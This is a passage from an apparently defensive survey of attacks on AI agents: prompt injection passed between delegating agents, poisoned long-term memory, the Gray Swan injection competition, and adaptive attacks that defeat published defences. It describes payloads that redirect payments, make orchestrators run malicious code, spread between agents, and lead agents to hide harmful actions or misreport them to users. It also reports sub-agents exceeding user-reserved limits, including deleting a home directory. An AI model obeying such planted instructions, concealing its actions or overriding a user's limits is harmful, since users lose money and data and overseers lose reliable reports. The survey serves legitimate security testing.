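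Attacks transferred less here than in the 2025 challenge. Jain and colleagues replayed winning attacks, which succeeded in 67.2% of trials on the model they had originally beaten but only 11.8% on the other two models. Attacks that had beaten GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, which fits the earlier finding that attacks on robust models also break weaker ones. But attacks that had beaten Opus, the most robust model on average, worked on Gemini in only 3 of 36 trials. Many of the Opus attacks may have exploited the password weakness, which Gemini largely lacks. A tester who used only attacks that beat the most robust model could therefore miss attacks that work on other models.

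## Delegation simulation: instructions passed between agents and across sessions

AgentDojo and the Agent Red Teaming challenge each tested one agent at a time, but in many products an orchestrator now divides a job among several sub-agents. A delegation simulation tests whether these agents pass on injected instructions, or authority the user never granted, along with the work.

When one agent hands a task to another, the receiver gets a message from another agent instead of a stranger's web page, and it may be unable to trace where a claim in that message came from. The receiver may also hold permissions that the sender lacks, so an attacker who injects instructions into an agent with few permissions can end up directing one with many, as in other confused deputy attacks.

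### One instruction, three agents

Suppose a user asks an orchestrator to prepare a list of supplier payments and adds that nobody should pay anything until she approves it. The orchestrator has two sub-agents, a reader that can open files but can't make payments and a payer with the reverse permissions. The payload in one invoice is a claim that an overdue balance must go to a new account before anyone processes the file.

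| Step | What happens | What could stop the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The orchestrator asks the reader to summarise the invoices | A filter removes the payload before the reader opens the file |
| 2 | The reader opens the invoice and believes the claim | The reader recognises the payload and leaves it out or flags it |
| 3 | The reader reports that the balance must be paid first | The report quotes the invoice and names its author |
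| 4 | The orchestrator orders the payer to pay | The orchestrator checks the invoice and the user's request |
| 5 | The payer accepts the order | The order includes the user's condition, and the payer obeys it |
| 6 | The payer calls the payment tool | Code outside the agents compares the call with the user's request |

At step 5, the payer's context may contain only an ordinary instruction from the agent that gives it all its instructions, with nothing that looks like an attack. A single agent with the same tools would have had both the invoice and the user's condition in its context when deciding whether to pay.

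### Hijacked orchestrators and self-spreading payloads

Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, attacked teams of agents built with three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT. One agent opened the attacker's page or file, which contained a fake error message, and reported that somebody had to run a program before it could read the content. The orchestrator had the program run to get past the error, and this gave the attacker remote control of the computer.

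The researchers ran each combination of framework, model, error message and user request ten times. With GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and two smaller models, all now obsolete, a malicious web page succeeded in 45% to 64% of runs, depending on the orchestrator. Three older injection templates succeeded in at most 1% of runs. GPT-4o never ran this kind of malicious code when the user asked for it directly. In some runs, a coding agent wrote warnings into the malicious code but reported success to the orchestrator, which then instructed it to run the code.

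By the usual definition, this attack is indirect prompt injection, since the payload sits in content that an agent reads. Triedman and colleagues present it as a different kind of attack, but the failure of three old templates shows only that those templates were weak. They also didn't test the payload on a single agent with all the tools, so their results can't show how much the hand-offs contributed.

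In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) studied payloads that make each agent copy them into its own output. They tested 360 pairs of user requests and attacks on chains of agents running on GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 Turbo. When each agent saw only part of the earlier conversation, payloads that didn't copy themselves rarely got past the second agent. Self-copying payloads got further, though they succeeded about 20% less often than when every agent saw the full history. For data theft, which requires several agents to cooperate, payloads that didn't copy themselves did better when agents saw the full history and the chain had more than three agents, probably because each agent had less to do.

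In a second experiment, Lee and Tiwari let up to 50 simulated townspeople talk in random pairs, starting with one infected agent. The payload reached all 50 in about 11 rounds if it also manipulated the score that decided which memories an agent recalled. Without that manipulation, it soon died out. A payload's spread can therefore depend on what agents recall as well as whom they talk to.

Newer attacks work without a fixed team of agents. In *AgentWorm* (2026), a single message makes an agent rewrite its own configuration, so the payload survives restarts and spreads to every new agent the infected agent contacts. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) describes payloads that spread between different people's assistants through the documents those people ask them to read and write.

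### The same task with and without a hand-off

Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, made the comparison that the earlier studies lacked. They wrote 180 questions about fictional events, put the correct answers in a file store, and added forged records supporting wrong ones. A careful reader could detect each forgery because it was dated earlier than the record it claimed to correct and lacked a reference line that every genuine record had.

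They tested two commercial coding agents. In Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 either searched the files itself or had to rely on a sub-agent running on the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5. In Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol worked alone or with the cheaper GPT-5.6 Terra. The table gives the number of questions out of 180 on which the forgery led to a wrong answer.

| Product and forgery | Strong model alone | Cheap model alone | Strong model with cheap sub-agent | Strong model with strong sub-agent |
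|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, archivist's note | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, five forged documents | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
| Codex, archivist's note | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |
| Codex, five forged documents | 99 | – | 122 | – |
| Codex, correction notice | 172 | – | 180 | – |

The last column is persuasive evidence that a hand-off does little harm here unless the sub-agent is a weaker reader. Delegation also produced no errors when the store contained no forgeries. But the paper's title overstates the result. With five forged documents, Claude Code's team made far fewer errors than Haiku alone, so Opus must have caught some of them. The claim that strong models almost never err on their own also holds only for some forgeries, since Sol, working alone, accepted the correction notice 172 times.

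In Claude Code's logs, the warning seems to have been lost in Haiku's reports to Opus. When Opus opened the five forged documents itself, it pointed out the missing reference line in all 180 runs. Haiku mentioned the problem in its reports in only 96 of 180 runs. Opus then gave the wrong answer in 54 of the 84 runs where the report left out the problem (64%) and in 21 of the 96 where the report included it (22%). But with the archivist's note, leaving out the warning made no clear difference, so the omission is probably only part of the explanation.

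These forgeries don't order the agent to do anything. When Wang and Mannby planted an explicit instruction to automated readers instead, it failed everywhere they tried it, so a delegation test that uses only injected commands would have missed the weakness. The forgeries did not work in a code repository, where an agent could check a claim with a single search.

The same forged report succeeded more often when it arrived as a sub-agent's result (102 of 120 trials) than as a message from a peer (18 of 39). In a separate simulation, a worker passed its conclusion to a second agent that couldn't see the source. The second agent repeated the error in 751 of the 757 cases where the worker had been fooled, even when it ran on Opus 5 or GPT-5.5. It had little chance of catching the error without the source, and it made no errors when given the source.

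Hand-offs can also make a system safer. In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) gave the same harmful browser tasks to GPT-4o in several arrangements. The user was malicious, so this tested misuse rather than injection. A single agent completed 10% of the tasks. An orchestrator with two specialised sub-agents completed 38%; the sub-agents received small steps that looked harmless by themselves. An orchestrator with one general sub-agent completed only 5%, and it refused 94% of the tasks at the planning stage, compared with 75% for the single agent.

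### When the user's limits get lost

When one agent delegates work to another, the second can exceed what the user authorized even if there is no attacker. In July 2026, a user asked Codex to clean up one project directory, and a sub-agent deleted most of the user's home directory. *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites this case and tests for the same problem with 600 ordinary office tasks. In each task, the user asks for some preparation and reserves certain actions, such as issuing a payment, for later approval. The agents have the tools to do both the preparation and the reserved actions.

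Across five models, single agents carried out a reserved action in an average of 0.4% of tasks, and networks of peers did so in 0.7%. Hierarchies, in which supervisors pass work down to the agents with tools, did so in 11.7%. They also finished more of the required work, 97.1% compared with about 86%. Going from one level of supervisors to three raised the rate of unauthorised actions from 2.7% to 19.8%.

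Xu and colleagues attribute this to supervisors that weaken or drop the user's limits when they restate the task. More than 70% of these losses happened at the first hand-off. This explanation fits some models much better than others. In three-level hierarchies running on Qwen3.7 Plus, agents carried out reserved actions in 33.5% of tasks, but the judging model found the limit missing or weakened in only 1.3%. Unless the judge missed nearly all the losses, most of those agents had received the limit and broken it anyway.

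Their mixed team shows both problems. These are averages over the four hierarchies they tested.

| Supervisors and workers | User's limit lost or weakened | Reserved action carried out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol leading GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.5% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol leading GPT-5.4 Nano | 50.9% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano leading GPT-5.4 Nano | 1.7% | 9.4% |

Sol often left the limit out of its instructions when supervising, but it seldom went too far as a worker. Nano passed the limit on but was less careful as a worker. A team with Sol supervising Nano had both weaknesses and did worse than either model working with copies of itself, so testers can't work out a team's risk from separate scores for each model.

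Xu and colleagues also compared two ways of preserving the limits. One checks every pending tool call against a policy drawn from the user's original request. The other passes a policy down the chain, and each agent may narrow but not widen it. The passed-down policy stopped every unauthorised action, but it reduced task completion by up to 36.3 percentage points because supervisors removed permissions that workers needed. Checking against the original request let a few unauthorised actions through and changed completion by at most 4.5 points.

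Neither kind of check can decide every case. *DelegateGuard* (2026) proves that a monitor that ignores both what an agent sends and how much it sends cannot prevent leaks through a channel that the agent is allowed to use and an outsider can observe. If the reader in the invoice example is allowed to email suppliers, a permission check alone won't stop it from sending one supplier another's prices.

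### Building the simulation

A tester starts with a team of agents that resembles the one to be released. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026), for example, sets up an orchestrator and five specialists to analyse financial documents, and specifies each agent's role, its tools and which other agents may send it messages. The tester then gives the same tasks to the team and to a single agent that has all the tools, testing each with and without the payload. The runs without a payload are essential because *MasDrift* shows that a team may exceed its authority even when nobody attacks it.

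Next, the tester compromises one agent. *ACIArena* (An, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this in three ways: putting a payload in what the agent reads, rewriting its standing instructions, or altering a message on its way to the next agent. The tester should compromise each agent in turn, because which one is most dangerous can depend on the attacker's goal. In one team running on GPT-4o, it was the critic when the attacker wanted to hijack the task and the assistant when the attacker wanted to steal data.

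This design shows what happens after one agent has fallen, but not how likely it is to fall. For the invoice attack, the tester needs both figures:

chance of harm = chance that the reader is fooled × chance of harm once it is fooled

If the payload fools the reader in 10% of runs, and 60% of those runs end in a payment, the attack succeeds in 6% of all runs. A reader that is harder to fool would lower the 10%, and a check on the payment tool would lower the 60%.

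The tester then changes the hand-off while keeping the payload the same. The sub-agent's report can be a free summary, a form with fixed fields, or a set of quotations with their sources. It can arrive as a tool result or as a colleague's message, with or without the full history. In a small trial by Wang and Mannby, requiring the sub-agent to quote the original record cut errors from 15 in 40 to 3 in 40. Warning that the files might be unreliable cut them to 1 in 40, but the sample was too small to show which worked better.

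Permissions need their own test variations. *DelegateGuard* covers where a sub-agent may send data, whether it can widen its own permissions or pass them on, and whether they still work after the user withdraws them. Each of these can be tested. In the invoice example, the tester could withdraw the payer's permission halfway through and see whether an order already sent still leads to a payment. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) sets a useful standard for the records: every agent's authority should be traceable to something a person granted.

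For each run, the tester records three results:

- **Distance.** The last agent whose output or actions the payload influenced. An agent that quotes the payload as a warning doesn't count.
- **Authority.** The most serious action that any agent attempted, whether it went through, and whether the compromised agent could have taken it alone.
- **Limits.** The hand-off at which each of the user's conditions was last intact, and whether an agent later broke it.

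An and colleagues reduce the spread of an attack to one number, the Propagation Vulnerability Index:

PVI = Σ (Lᵢ ÷ ΣLⱼ) × ASRᵢ

Lᵢ is the number of steps from compromised agent i to the final answer, ASRᵢ is the success rate of attacks through that agent, and ΣLⱼ is the total number of steps for all agents. Suppose three agents are three, two and one steps from the answer, and attacks through them succeed 20%, 50% and 80% of the time. The PVI is 3/6 × 20% + 2/6 × 50% + 1/6 × 80% = 40%, while the plain average is 50%. The index gives more weight to attacks that travel further, but it doesn't show where failed attacks stopped, so a tester still needs to know how far the attack travelled in each run.

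Their 1,356 test cases also show why attack success rates should be read alongside the team's utility and the attacker's goal. On coding tasks with GPT-4o-mini, hijacking attempts succeeded 20% of the time against the CAMEL framework and 100% against MetaGPT, but CAMEL completed only 14% of its tasks without an attack. In another test, repeating the user's task to MetaGPT's agents cut the success rate of sabotage from 80% to zero but raised that of data theft from 60% to 72%, perhaps because the data-theft payloads were embedded in the task that the defence repeated.

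### Memory as a hand-off to a later session

An agent that saves a note for later is handing work to its own next session. In that session, the agent treats the note as its own memory, and the document it came from may no longer be available. An attacker can therefore plant a payload that stays inactive until an ordinary request triggers it.

Atta, Bhatt and colleagues (2025), in *Logic-layer Prompt Control Injection (LPCI)*, divide this kind of attack into injection, storage, trigger and execution stages. They ran about 1,700 tests on five models, using methods such as encoded payloads, delayed triggers, false roles saved in memory and poisoned documents. They report that unsafe instructions ran in 43% of tests. The lead author works for Qorvex, a consultancy whose security controls the paper proposes.

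The study's evidence is weak. Its 43% success rate gives five models equal weight, although Gemini 2.5 Pro had only 96 tests and the others had at least 400 each. Pooling the tests gives 646 successes in 1,701, or 38%. The abstract puts the highest rate at 49%, but the results give 71% for Gemini. The study doesn't identify the versions of ChatGPT and Claude. Most seriously, it doesn't separate the results by type of attack or by session, so readers can't tell how many payloads waited in memory and how many ran immediately. It also credits the proposed controls with blocking 84.94% of attacks, the same rate at which ChatGPT blocked them without the controls. The paper's four phases are a reasonable outline for a test, but its results don't establish how often delayed attacks work.

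*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) measures the phases separately. It joins AgentDojo tasks into 155 sequences of sessions. The agent starts each session with a fresh context, so a payload from an earlier session can reach it only through memory. The payload appears once, at the end of one tool's output, usually in the first session. These are the results for GPT-5.6 Luna with five memory systems and a payload the researchers had not refined.

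| Memory system | Payload stored | Payload retrieved in later tasks | Attacker's goal achieved in later tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% |

Graphiti stored the payload almost every time but often failed to retrieve it, because its searches return short facts instead of the full text. A-MEM retrieved the payload in 89.8% of tasks, but the agent acted on it in only 23.4% of those, which gives the 21.0% in the table. Checking only whether the payload was in memory would have made four of the five systems look equally vulnerable.

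Yang and colleagues then had a model refine the payload for each memory system. With Mem0, the share of sequences with at least one later success rose from 14.5% to 39.8%, but success in the session where the agent first read the payload fell from 21.0% to 9.7%. With Graphiti, the share with a later success rose only from 24.7% to 30.1%, while first-session success fell from 23.1% to 4.3%. A tester who stopped after the first session would have concluded that the refined payloads were weaker.

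Payloads also multiplied, because an agent that acts on a poisoned memory may save a record of what it did, and that record becomes a second copy of the payload. Among tasks that retrieved the refined payload with A-MEM, 63% retrieved at least one such copy. Deleting the original entry may therefore not end the attack, so a tester should delete it and check whether the attack continues.

*Hidden in Memory* found that documents could also plant false memories in the commercial assistants ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and that defensive prompts worked inconsistently. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites that paper's highest storage rate, 99.8% for one model, and reports that agents took the attacker's intended action in 60% to 89% of evaluations in which they had retrieved the memory. That is far above the rates in *MemoryDojo* for unrefined payloads,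 but neither figure measures how often a whole attack succeeds.

The amount already in memory can change the result. When Yang and colleagues loaded about 50 harmless conversations before the tasks began, Letta retrieved the payload in only 7.9% of later tasks and the agent never acted on it. With Memora, the attack still succeeded at least once in 45% of sequences. A tester should therefore plant the payload in both an empty memory and a full one, and save a copy of the memory before and after planting. During the waiting period, the tester should run ordinary sessions with no further input from the attacker. To activate the payload, the tester gives the agent one task related to the planted memory and one unrelated task, then repeats both with the copy saved before planting. The agent must no longer have access to the original document by then, or it might read the payload again.

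## The 2026 Indirect Prompt Injection Arena: attacks the user does not notice

Most of the tests so far count an attack as successful even if the agent then tells the user what it did. A user who hears about an attack quickly may be able to cancel a payment or change a password, so an attack that stays hidden can do more harm. Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a public competition first held in late 2025, therefore counted an attack as successful only if the agent performed the harmful action and its final reply showed no sign of the attack. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that participants met this standard against all 13 models.

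The second condition concerns the final reply because that is usually all the user reads. Most products also log the agent's tool calls, but Dziemian and colleagues argue that these logs are too long and complex for people to check effectively.

### Two judges

In the paper's main example, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. One email is a fake marketing message from the attacker. It contains instructions for the assistant to mark a different email, about a critical deadline, as read and leave it out of the summary. If the attack works, the user gets an ordinary-looking summary and may miss the deadline.

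Two judges decide whether such an attack succeeded. The tool judge is a program that compares the agent's tool calls with the harmful call the scenario specifies, here marking that particular email as read. The prompt judge is a language model that scores the reply from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, with a pass mark of 7 on each. Its input excludes the payload, which makes it harder for the attacker to fool. The researchers took the pass mark from earlier competitions and did not tune it on this data.

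In another scenario, the user asked for a single pack of coffee, and the payload on the product page gave reasons to buy a pack of three. The prompt judge passed the attack because the agent's reply looked normal, but the tool judge failed it because the agent bought the single pack. Conversely, an assistant that marked the deadline email as read and then warned the user about strange instructions would satisfy only the tool judge.

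A reply can count as hiding the attack even if it mentions the harmful action. In one coding scenario, a payload in a project's build file is meant to make the agent run a destructive command and tell the user that this was a recommended cleanup step. In a shopping scenario, the agent posts a one-star review and tells the user that it posted five stars. The programmer learns that a command ran and might investigate, while the shopper is told the opposite of what happened. A developer who adopts the double condition should count these two kinds of deception separately.

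Of the 41 scenarios, 32 used both judges, two used only the prompt judge, and seven used only the tool judge. In those seven, an attack could succeed even if the agent's reply revealed it. Gray Swan's own summary, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026), is therefore slightly wrong to state that an attack counted only if the agent also hid it.

### What the attackers could see and do

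The 464 participants competed for $40,000. The agent had tools such as email or smart-home controls in 18 scenarios, worked in a software project in 15, and operated a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard in eight. Each scenario started partway through a conversation and left one gap for the payload, where an outsider could plausibly write. The harmful actions were close to what the agent was already doing, as in near-target attacks.

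Participants could read the whole conversation and knew which harmful action they had to cause. They could see which tools the agent had used so far, but not the tools' full descriptions. The agent then had one turn, which could include several tool calls. After reading the result, the participant chose whether to submit the attack for judging.

Participants made 271,588 attempts and submitted 67,634 of them, of which 8,648 succeeded. The successes were 3.2% of attempts, or 12.8% of submissions. The published attack success rates divide successes by attempts.

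### How often attacks succeeded, and how widely

Attacks succeeded in 4.8% of attempts with tool use, 3.1% with computer use and 2.5% with coding. The coding conversations came from real transcripts, while the tool outputs were written in advance or generated by a model. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the coding scenarios may have looked more like the models' safety training. If they are right, the more artificial scenarios may make agents look more vulnerable than they would be in real use. The computer-use average also covers only 10 of the 13 models, because the other three can't process images.

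The differences between models were larger. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate, at 0.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, at 8.5%. Both were more vulnerable when operating a computer than when using other tools (1.1% versus 0.6% for Opus, and 16.2% versus 8.9% for Gemini).

The two judges' results show how much of this gap comes from the requirement to hide the attack. The last column is the attack success rate divided by the share of harmful actions that also passed the prompt judge, except for Gemini's figure, which the researchers report directly.

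| Model | Attack success rate | Harmful actions that also passed the prompt judge | Harmful action performed, hidden or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 23.7% | about 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% | 37.1% | about 3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% | 41.9% | about 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | about 53% | about 16% |

Gemini's attack success rate is 17 times that of Opus, but Gemini performed the harmful action only about eight times as often. Opus was both harder to hijack and more likely to reveal the attack afterwards. Revealing the attack helps when the user can still undo the damage, but it helps little if the agent has already sent the company's accounts to a stranger. A developer therefore needs the last column as well as the first.

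A model with a low average attack success rate can still be vulnerable in many scenarios. The researchers report individual results for 37 of the 41 scenarios, leaving out four from a pilot round. Participants broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. They broke Opus 4.5 in 13 (35.1%), even though its average attack success rate was only 0.5%.

The two figures for Opus also suggest that its weaknesses were concentrated. Participants made about 12,000 attempts against it, or roughly 324 per scenario. If every attempt had had an independent 0.5% chance, the share of scenarios broken at least once would have been

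1 − (1 − 0.005)^324 ≈ 80%

The actual share was less than half of that, so Opus must have been much weaker in some scenarios than in others. Even the 24 unbroken scenarios may not be safe. If a scenario received 324 attempts and all failed, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.9% at the 95% confidence level.

Tests with an automated attacker can show the same contrast. The Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes tests of Beam, an open model, in which Gray Swan's attacker Shade could make up to 200 attempts per scenario. Individual attempts seldom worked, but repeated attempts could still find a working attack in most scenarios.

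The 0.5% rate is the share of attacks that succeed, so the number of successes depends on how many attacks an agent receives. If ten emails a day carried payloads as effective as those in the Arena, about one would succeed every 20 days. Dziemian argues that even 0.5% is serious because an agent may process thousands of outside inputs a day, but most of those inputs are not attacks.

### Capability and robustness

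More capable models tended to be slightly harder to attack, but not reliably so. Dziemian and colleagues found a correlation of −0.31 between attack success rates and scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. AgentDojo's original results and the 2025 challenge had suggested that more capable models were easier to attack.

With only 13 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.74 to 0.29, so the data are compatible with a strong protective effect or a mild harmful one. Comparisons between individual models are more informative. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the science test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Within the Claude 4.5 family, the more capable models were harder to attack. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its capability. CAISI,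 which helped to analyse the data, recommends in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that people choosing a model for an agent compare models' security directly.

### Replaying 2,679 attacks

Dziemian and colleagues tested whether attacks that succeed on one model also work on others. They took up to nine successful attacks for each pairing of a model and a scenario, 2,679 in total, and ran them on all 13 models and two more. The success rate ranged from 2.5% on Opus 4.5 to 53% on Qwen3 VL 235B, an open model. As with the ART benchmark, choosing only attacks that had already succeeded raised the rates. Developers have since used the collection to test new models before release.

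The results also depended on which model an attack had originally beaten.

| Attacks that had beaten | Number | Success on Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | 50% or more | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | over 10% | 12% or more, up to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 or Grok 4 | 454 | 1–5% | over 10% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% | 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on the more vulnerable models |

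Attacks that worked on strong models usually worked on weak ones, but rarely the other way around. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that simple tricks are enough to beat a weak model, but that beating a strong one requires exploiting a more fundamental weakness in how models follow instructions.

Differences between scenarios may also explain part of the pattern. The collection includes attacks on Opus only from scenarios in which someone broke Opus, and those were probably easier for attackers in general. The attacks on Qwen came from a wider range of scenarios, including some in which nobody broke Opus. Separating an attack's strength from the ease of its scenario would require comparing attacks within the same scenarios. There are also only 44 attacks on Opus, so the 44% at the bottom of the range has a margin of error of about 15 points.

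In the summary, Dziemian goes further and warns that an attacker who cracks the most robust model will probably crack everything. The AgentBeats results are a reason for caution about this claim, since most attacks that beat the most robust model there failed on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks that beat the most robust model are a good starting point for a test, but a tester should add attacks found on the model about to be released.

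Many attacks also failed when the researchers repeated them on the same model they had first worked against. For the Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. One replay per attack is enough to compare averages over thousands of attacks, but it gives little evidence of whether a particular attack works reliably.

### One template in 21 scenarios

The researchers also looked for attacks that participants reused with only small changes. They converted the text of each attack into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, linked attacks with very similar lists, and kept groups that covered at least three scenarios. The largest group contained 63 attacks, which worked in 21 scenarios and on 9 models. All of them presented the conversation as a simulation with a control panel, so that the payload looked like a command from whoever was running the simulation. Four smaller groups each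 covered three to eight scenarios.

The 63 attacks cover at most a third of the 189 possible combinations of nine models and 21 scenarios, so the template did not work on every model in every scenario. Across the whole competition, attempts that framed the task as a simulation, game or fiction succeeded only slightly more often than average, at 3.7% compared with 3.2% for all attempts. One participant wrote all 63 attacks, so the template's reach may owe a lot to that person's skill and persistence.

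No technique stood out by much. A language model labelled the attempts by technique, and the most successful one, imitating the agent's own reasoning, worked 4.3% of the time. Ordering the agent to act silently worked 3.0% of the time, even though the competition rewarded hidden attacks. Switching languages worked 1.9% of the time, which doesn't support the idea that a foreign language helps an attacker. These comparisons are rough because participants chose which models and scenarios to try each technique on.

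The template still matters for testing because someone who found it in one scenario could have tried it in the others with almost no extra effort. A tester should therefore try every successful payload in all the agent's other tasks.

### Are the rates an upper bound?

Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks, because real attackers would know much less. An outsider who sends an email usually can't read the user's conversation with the assistant, and would have to guess which tools it has and how it identifies the email about the deadline. The researchers also asked companies to switch off any filters they run around their models, but a commercial product may have such filters on.

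Even so, the claim is too strong. An upper bound on vulnerability has to hold for the best attacker, but these rates are averages over everyone's attempts, including early experiments and weak attacks. Someone who starts with a proven payload can do far better. The attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded at least 44% of the time on every other model, although none of those models had an attack success rate above 8.5% in the competition.

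The scoring also lowers the rates. An attack that made Gemini 2.5 Pro perform the harmful action but left a clue in the reply usually counted as a failure, which roughly halved the model's rate. Working attacks that participants never submitted also counted as failures. Because the agent had only one turn, the competition did not measure attacks that build up over several turns.

The models' settings make it harder to judge whether the measured attack success rates are too high or too low. Most models ran with thinking, the step-by-step reasoning before an answer, switched off. In the replay experiment, attacks succeeded 35% of the time on Kimi K2 without thinking and 30% on the version with it, so the Arena may have made some models look more vulnerable than they are in normal use. But this comparison covers only one pair of models, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which ran with thinking on, had the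 highest attack success rate in the competition.

The rates probably overstate the chance of success for a stranger who sends one untested payload to a well-defended product, and understate it for a practised attacker who has already tried the payload on a similar agent. Dziemian and colleagues make a related point elsewhere in the paper, where they warn against reading the absolute rates as measures of security in real deployments.

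The ranking of the models is more trustworthy than their success rates. Participants saw the models under random names, which reduced the effect of reputation. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, and the number of attackers was not clearly related to the success rate. But effort was uneven, since the 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of all activity, and GPT-5.1 was included only for the last part of the competition. A small difference between two models could reflect which of them a few experts chose to attack.

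Gray Swan's post also overstates the significance of the steady rate at which successes accumulated. The researchers removed only exact duplicates, so a participant could add successes by making small changes to a template that already worked. The steady rate is therefore weak evidence that attackers kept finding new vulnerabilities.

### Later rounds in 2026

Gray Swan planned to repeat the competition every quarter with new scenarios and models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* lists rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. It describes scenarios built around actions that are hard to undo, such as leaking or destroying data, compromising a system and making payments.

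The largest round so far, Indirect Prompt Injection Black, opened in October. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI, with new scenarios each week until 2 November. According to the Beam report, participants attacked production agent harnesses, the programs that run a model in a finished product. Using these harnesses addresses one of the main objections to the first round, which tested models with their outer filters off. The harness could make a large difference, since most of the attacks that Nguyen and colleagues repeated in commercial coding agents failed.

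The rounds may become harder to compare. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that attacking agents takes much more technical skill than fooling a chatbot did, and that fewer people are now able and willing to do it. If success rates fall from one round to the next, the agents may have improved, or the competition may have lost some of its best attackers.

Replaying old attacks on new models avoids that problem because the attacks stay the same. In the original replay experiment, the collected attacks succeeded 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, though nobody had written any of them for the newer model. Developers also receive the attacks on their own models and on open models, so, as with the 2025 challenge, training on those attacks may explain part of a later model's improvement.

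Gray Swan published the scenarios and the judges, but only 95 of the attacks, all of which had succeeded against Qwen3 VL 235B and failed on every closed model. If an outside developer ran those 95 on a closed model and they all failed, the developer would learn almost nothing and would need to write new attacks for the published scenarios.

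## Attackers who adapt to the defence

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of adaptive attacker. A defence-adaptive attacker knows how the defence works. An iterative-adaptive attacker tries a payload, looks at the result and revises it. The strongest attackers combine both approaches.

### Twelve defences, attacked again

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 recent defences. The original papers for most of these reported attack success rates near zero. Ten of the defences are for prompt injection, and the other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are for jailbreaks.

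- **Prompting.** Spotlighting uses delimiters to mark which text the model should trust. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. RPO adds an automatically optimised safety prompt.
- **Training.** Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta-SecAlign train the model on examples of attacks.
- **Filtering.** Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor screen text with a separate classifier.
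- **Hidden checks.** Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and treats failure as a sign of injection. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a request for a summary, and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool call anyway.

All the attacks on these defences follow one loop:

1. **Propose.** The attacker writes one or more candidate payloads.
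2. **Score.** The attacker runs them against the defended system and measures how close each came to working.
3. **Select.** The attacker keeps the most promising ones.
4. **Update.** The attacker revises the payloads, or the method that writes them, and starts again.

If the score records only success or failure, nearly all early candidates get the same low score and the attacker's search becomes guesswork. One of the attacks therefore used a second model to grade near misses from 1 to 10. A careless score can also mislead the search. In the tests on StruQ, the attacker could score well just by repeating a string many times, but those scores didn't measure how well the defence worked.

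Nasr and colleagues used four versions of the loop. The gradient method uses the model's internal parameters to calculate which wording changes would make the harmful output more likely. This method is unreliable on text, because a word can't change by a small amount as a pixel can. Nasr and colleagues tried it only on RPO. In the reinforcement learning method, an attacker model makes five attempts per session, and training then makes its higher-scoring attempts more likely. In the search method, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrites the best earlier payloads, with up to 800 queries to the target. In the fourth version, more than 500 people attacked the defences by hand in a competition with $20,000 in prizes.

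Reinforcement learning beat StruQ in every case, Circuit Breakers in 100% and RPO in 98%. Against Data Sentinel, it got the model to do the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as if there had been no defence. Meta-SecAlign had reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo, and the search method raised it to 96%. The table gives results for the other defences on 80 AgentDojo pairs, where the fixed payload is one of the benchmark's own. (The Protect AI figures leave out some attack goals.)

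| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed payload | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive search | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% |

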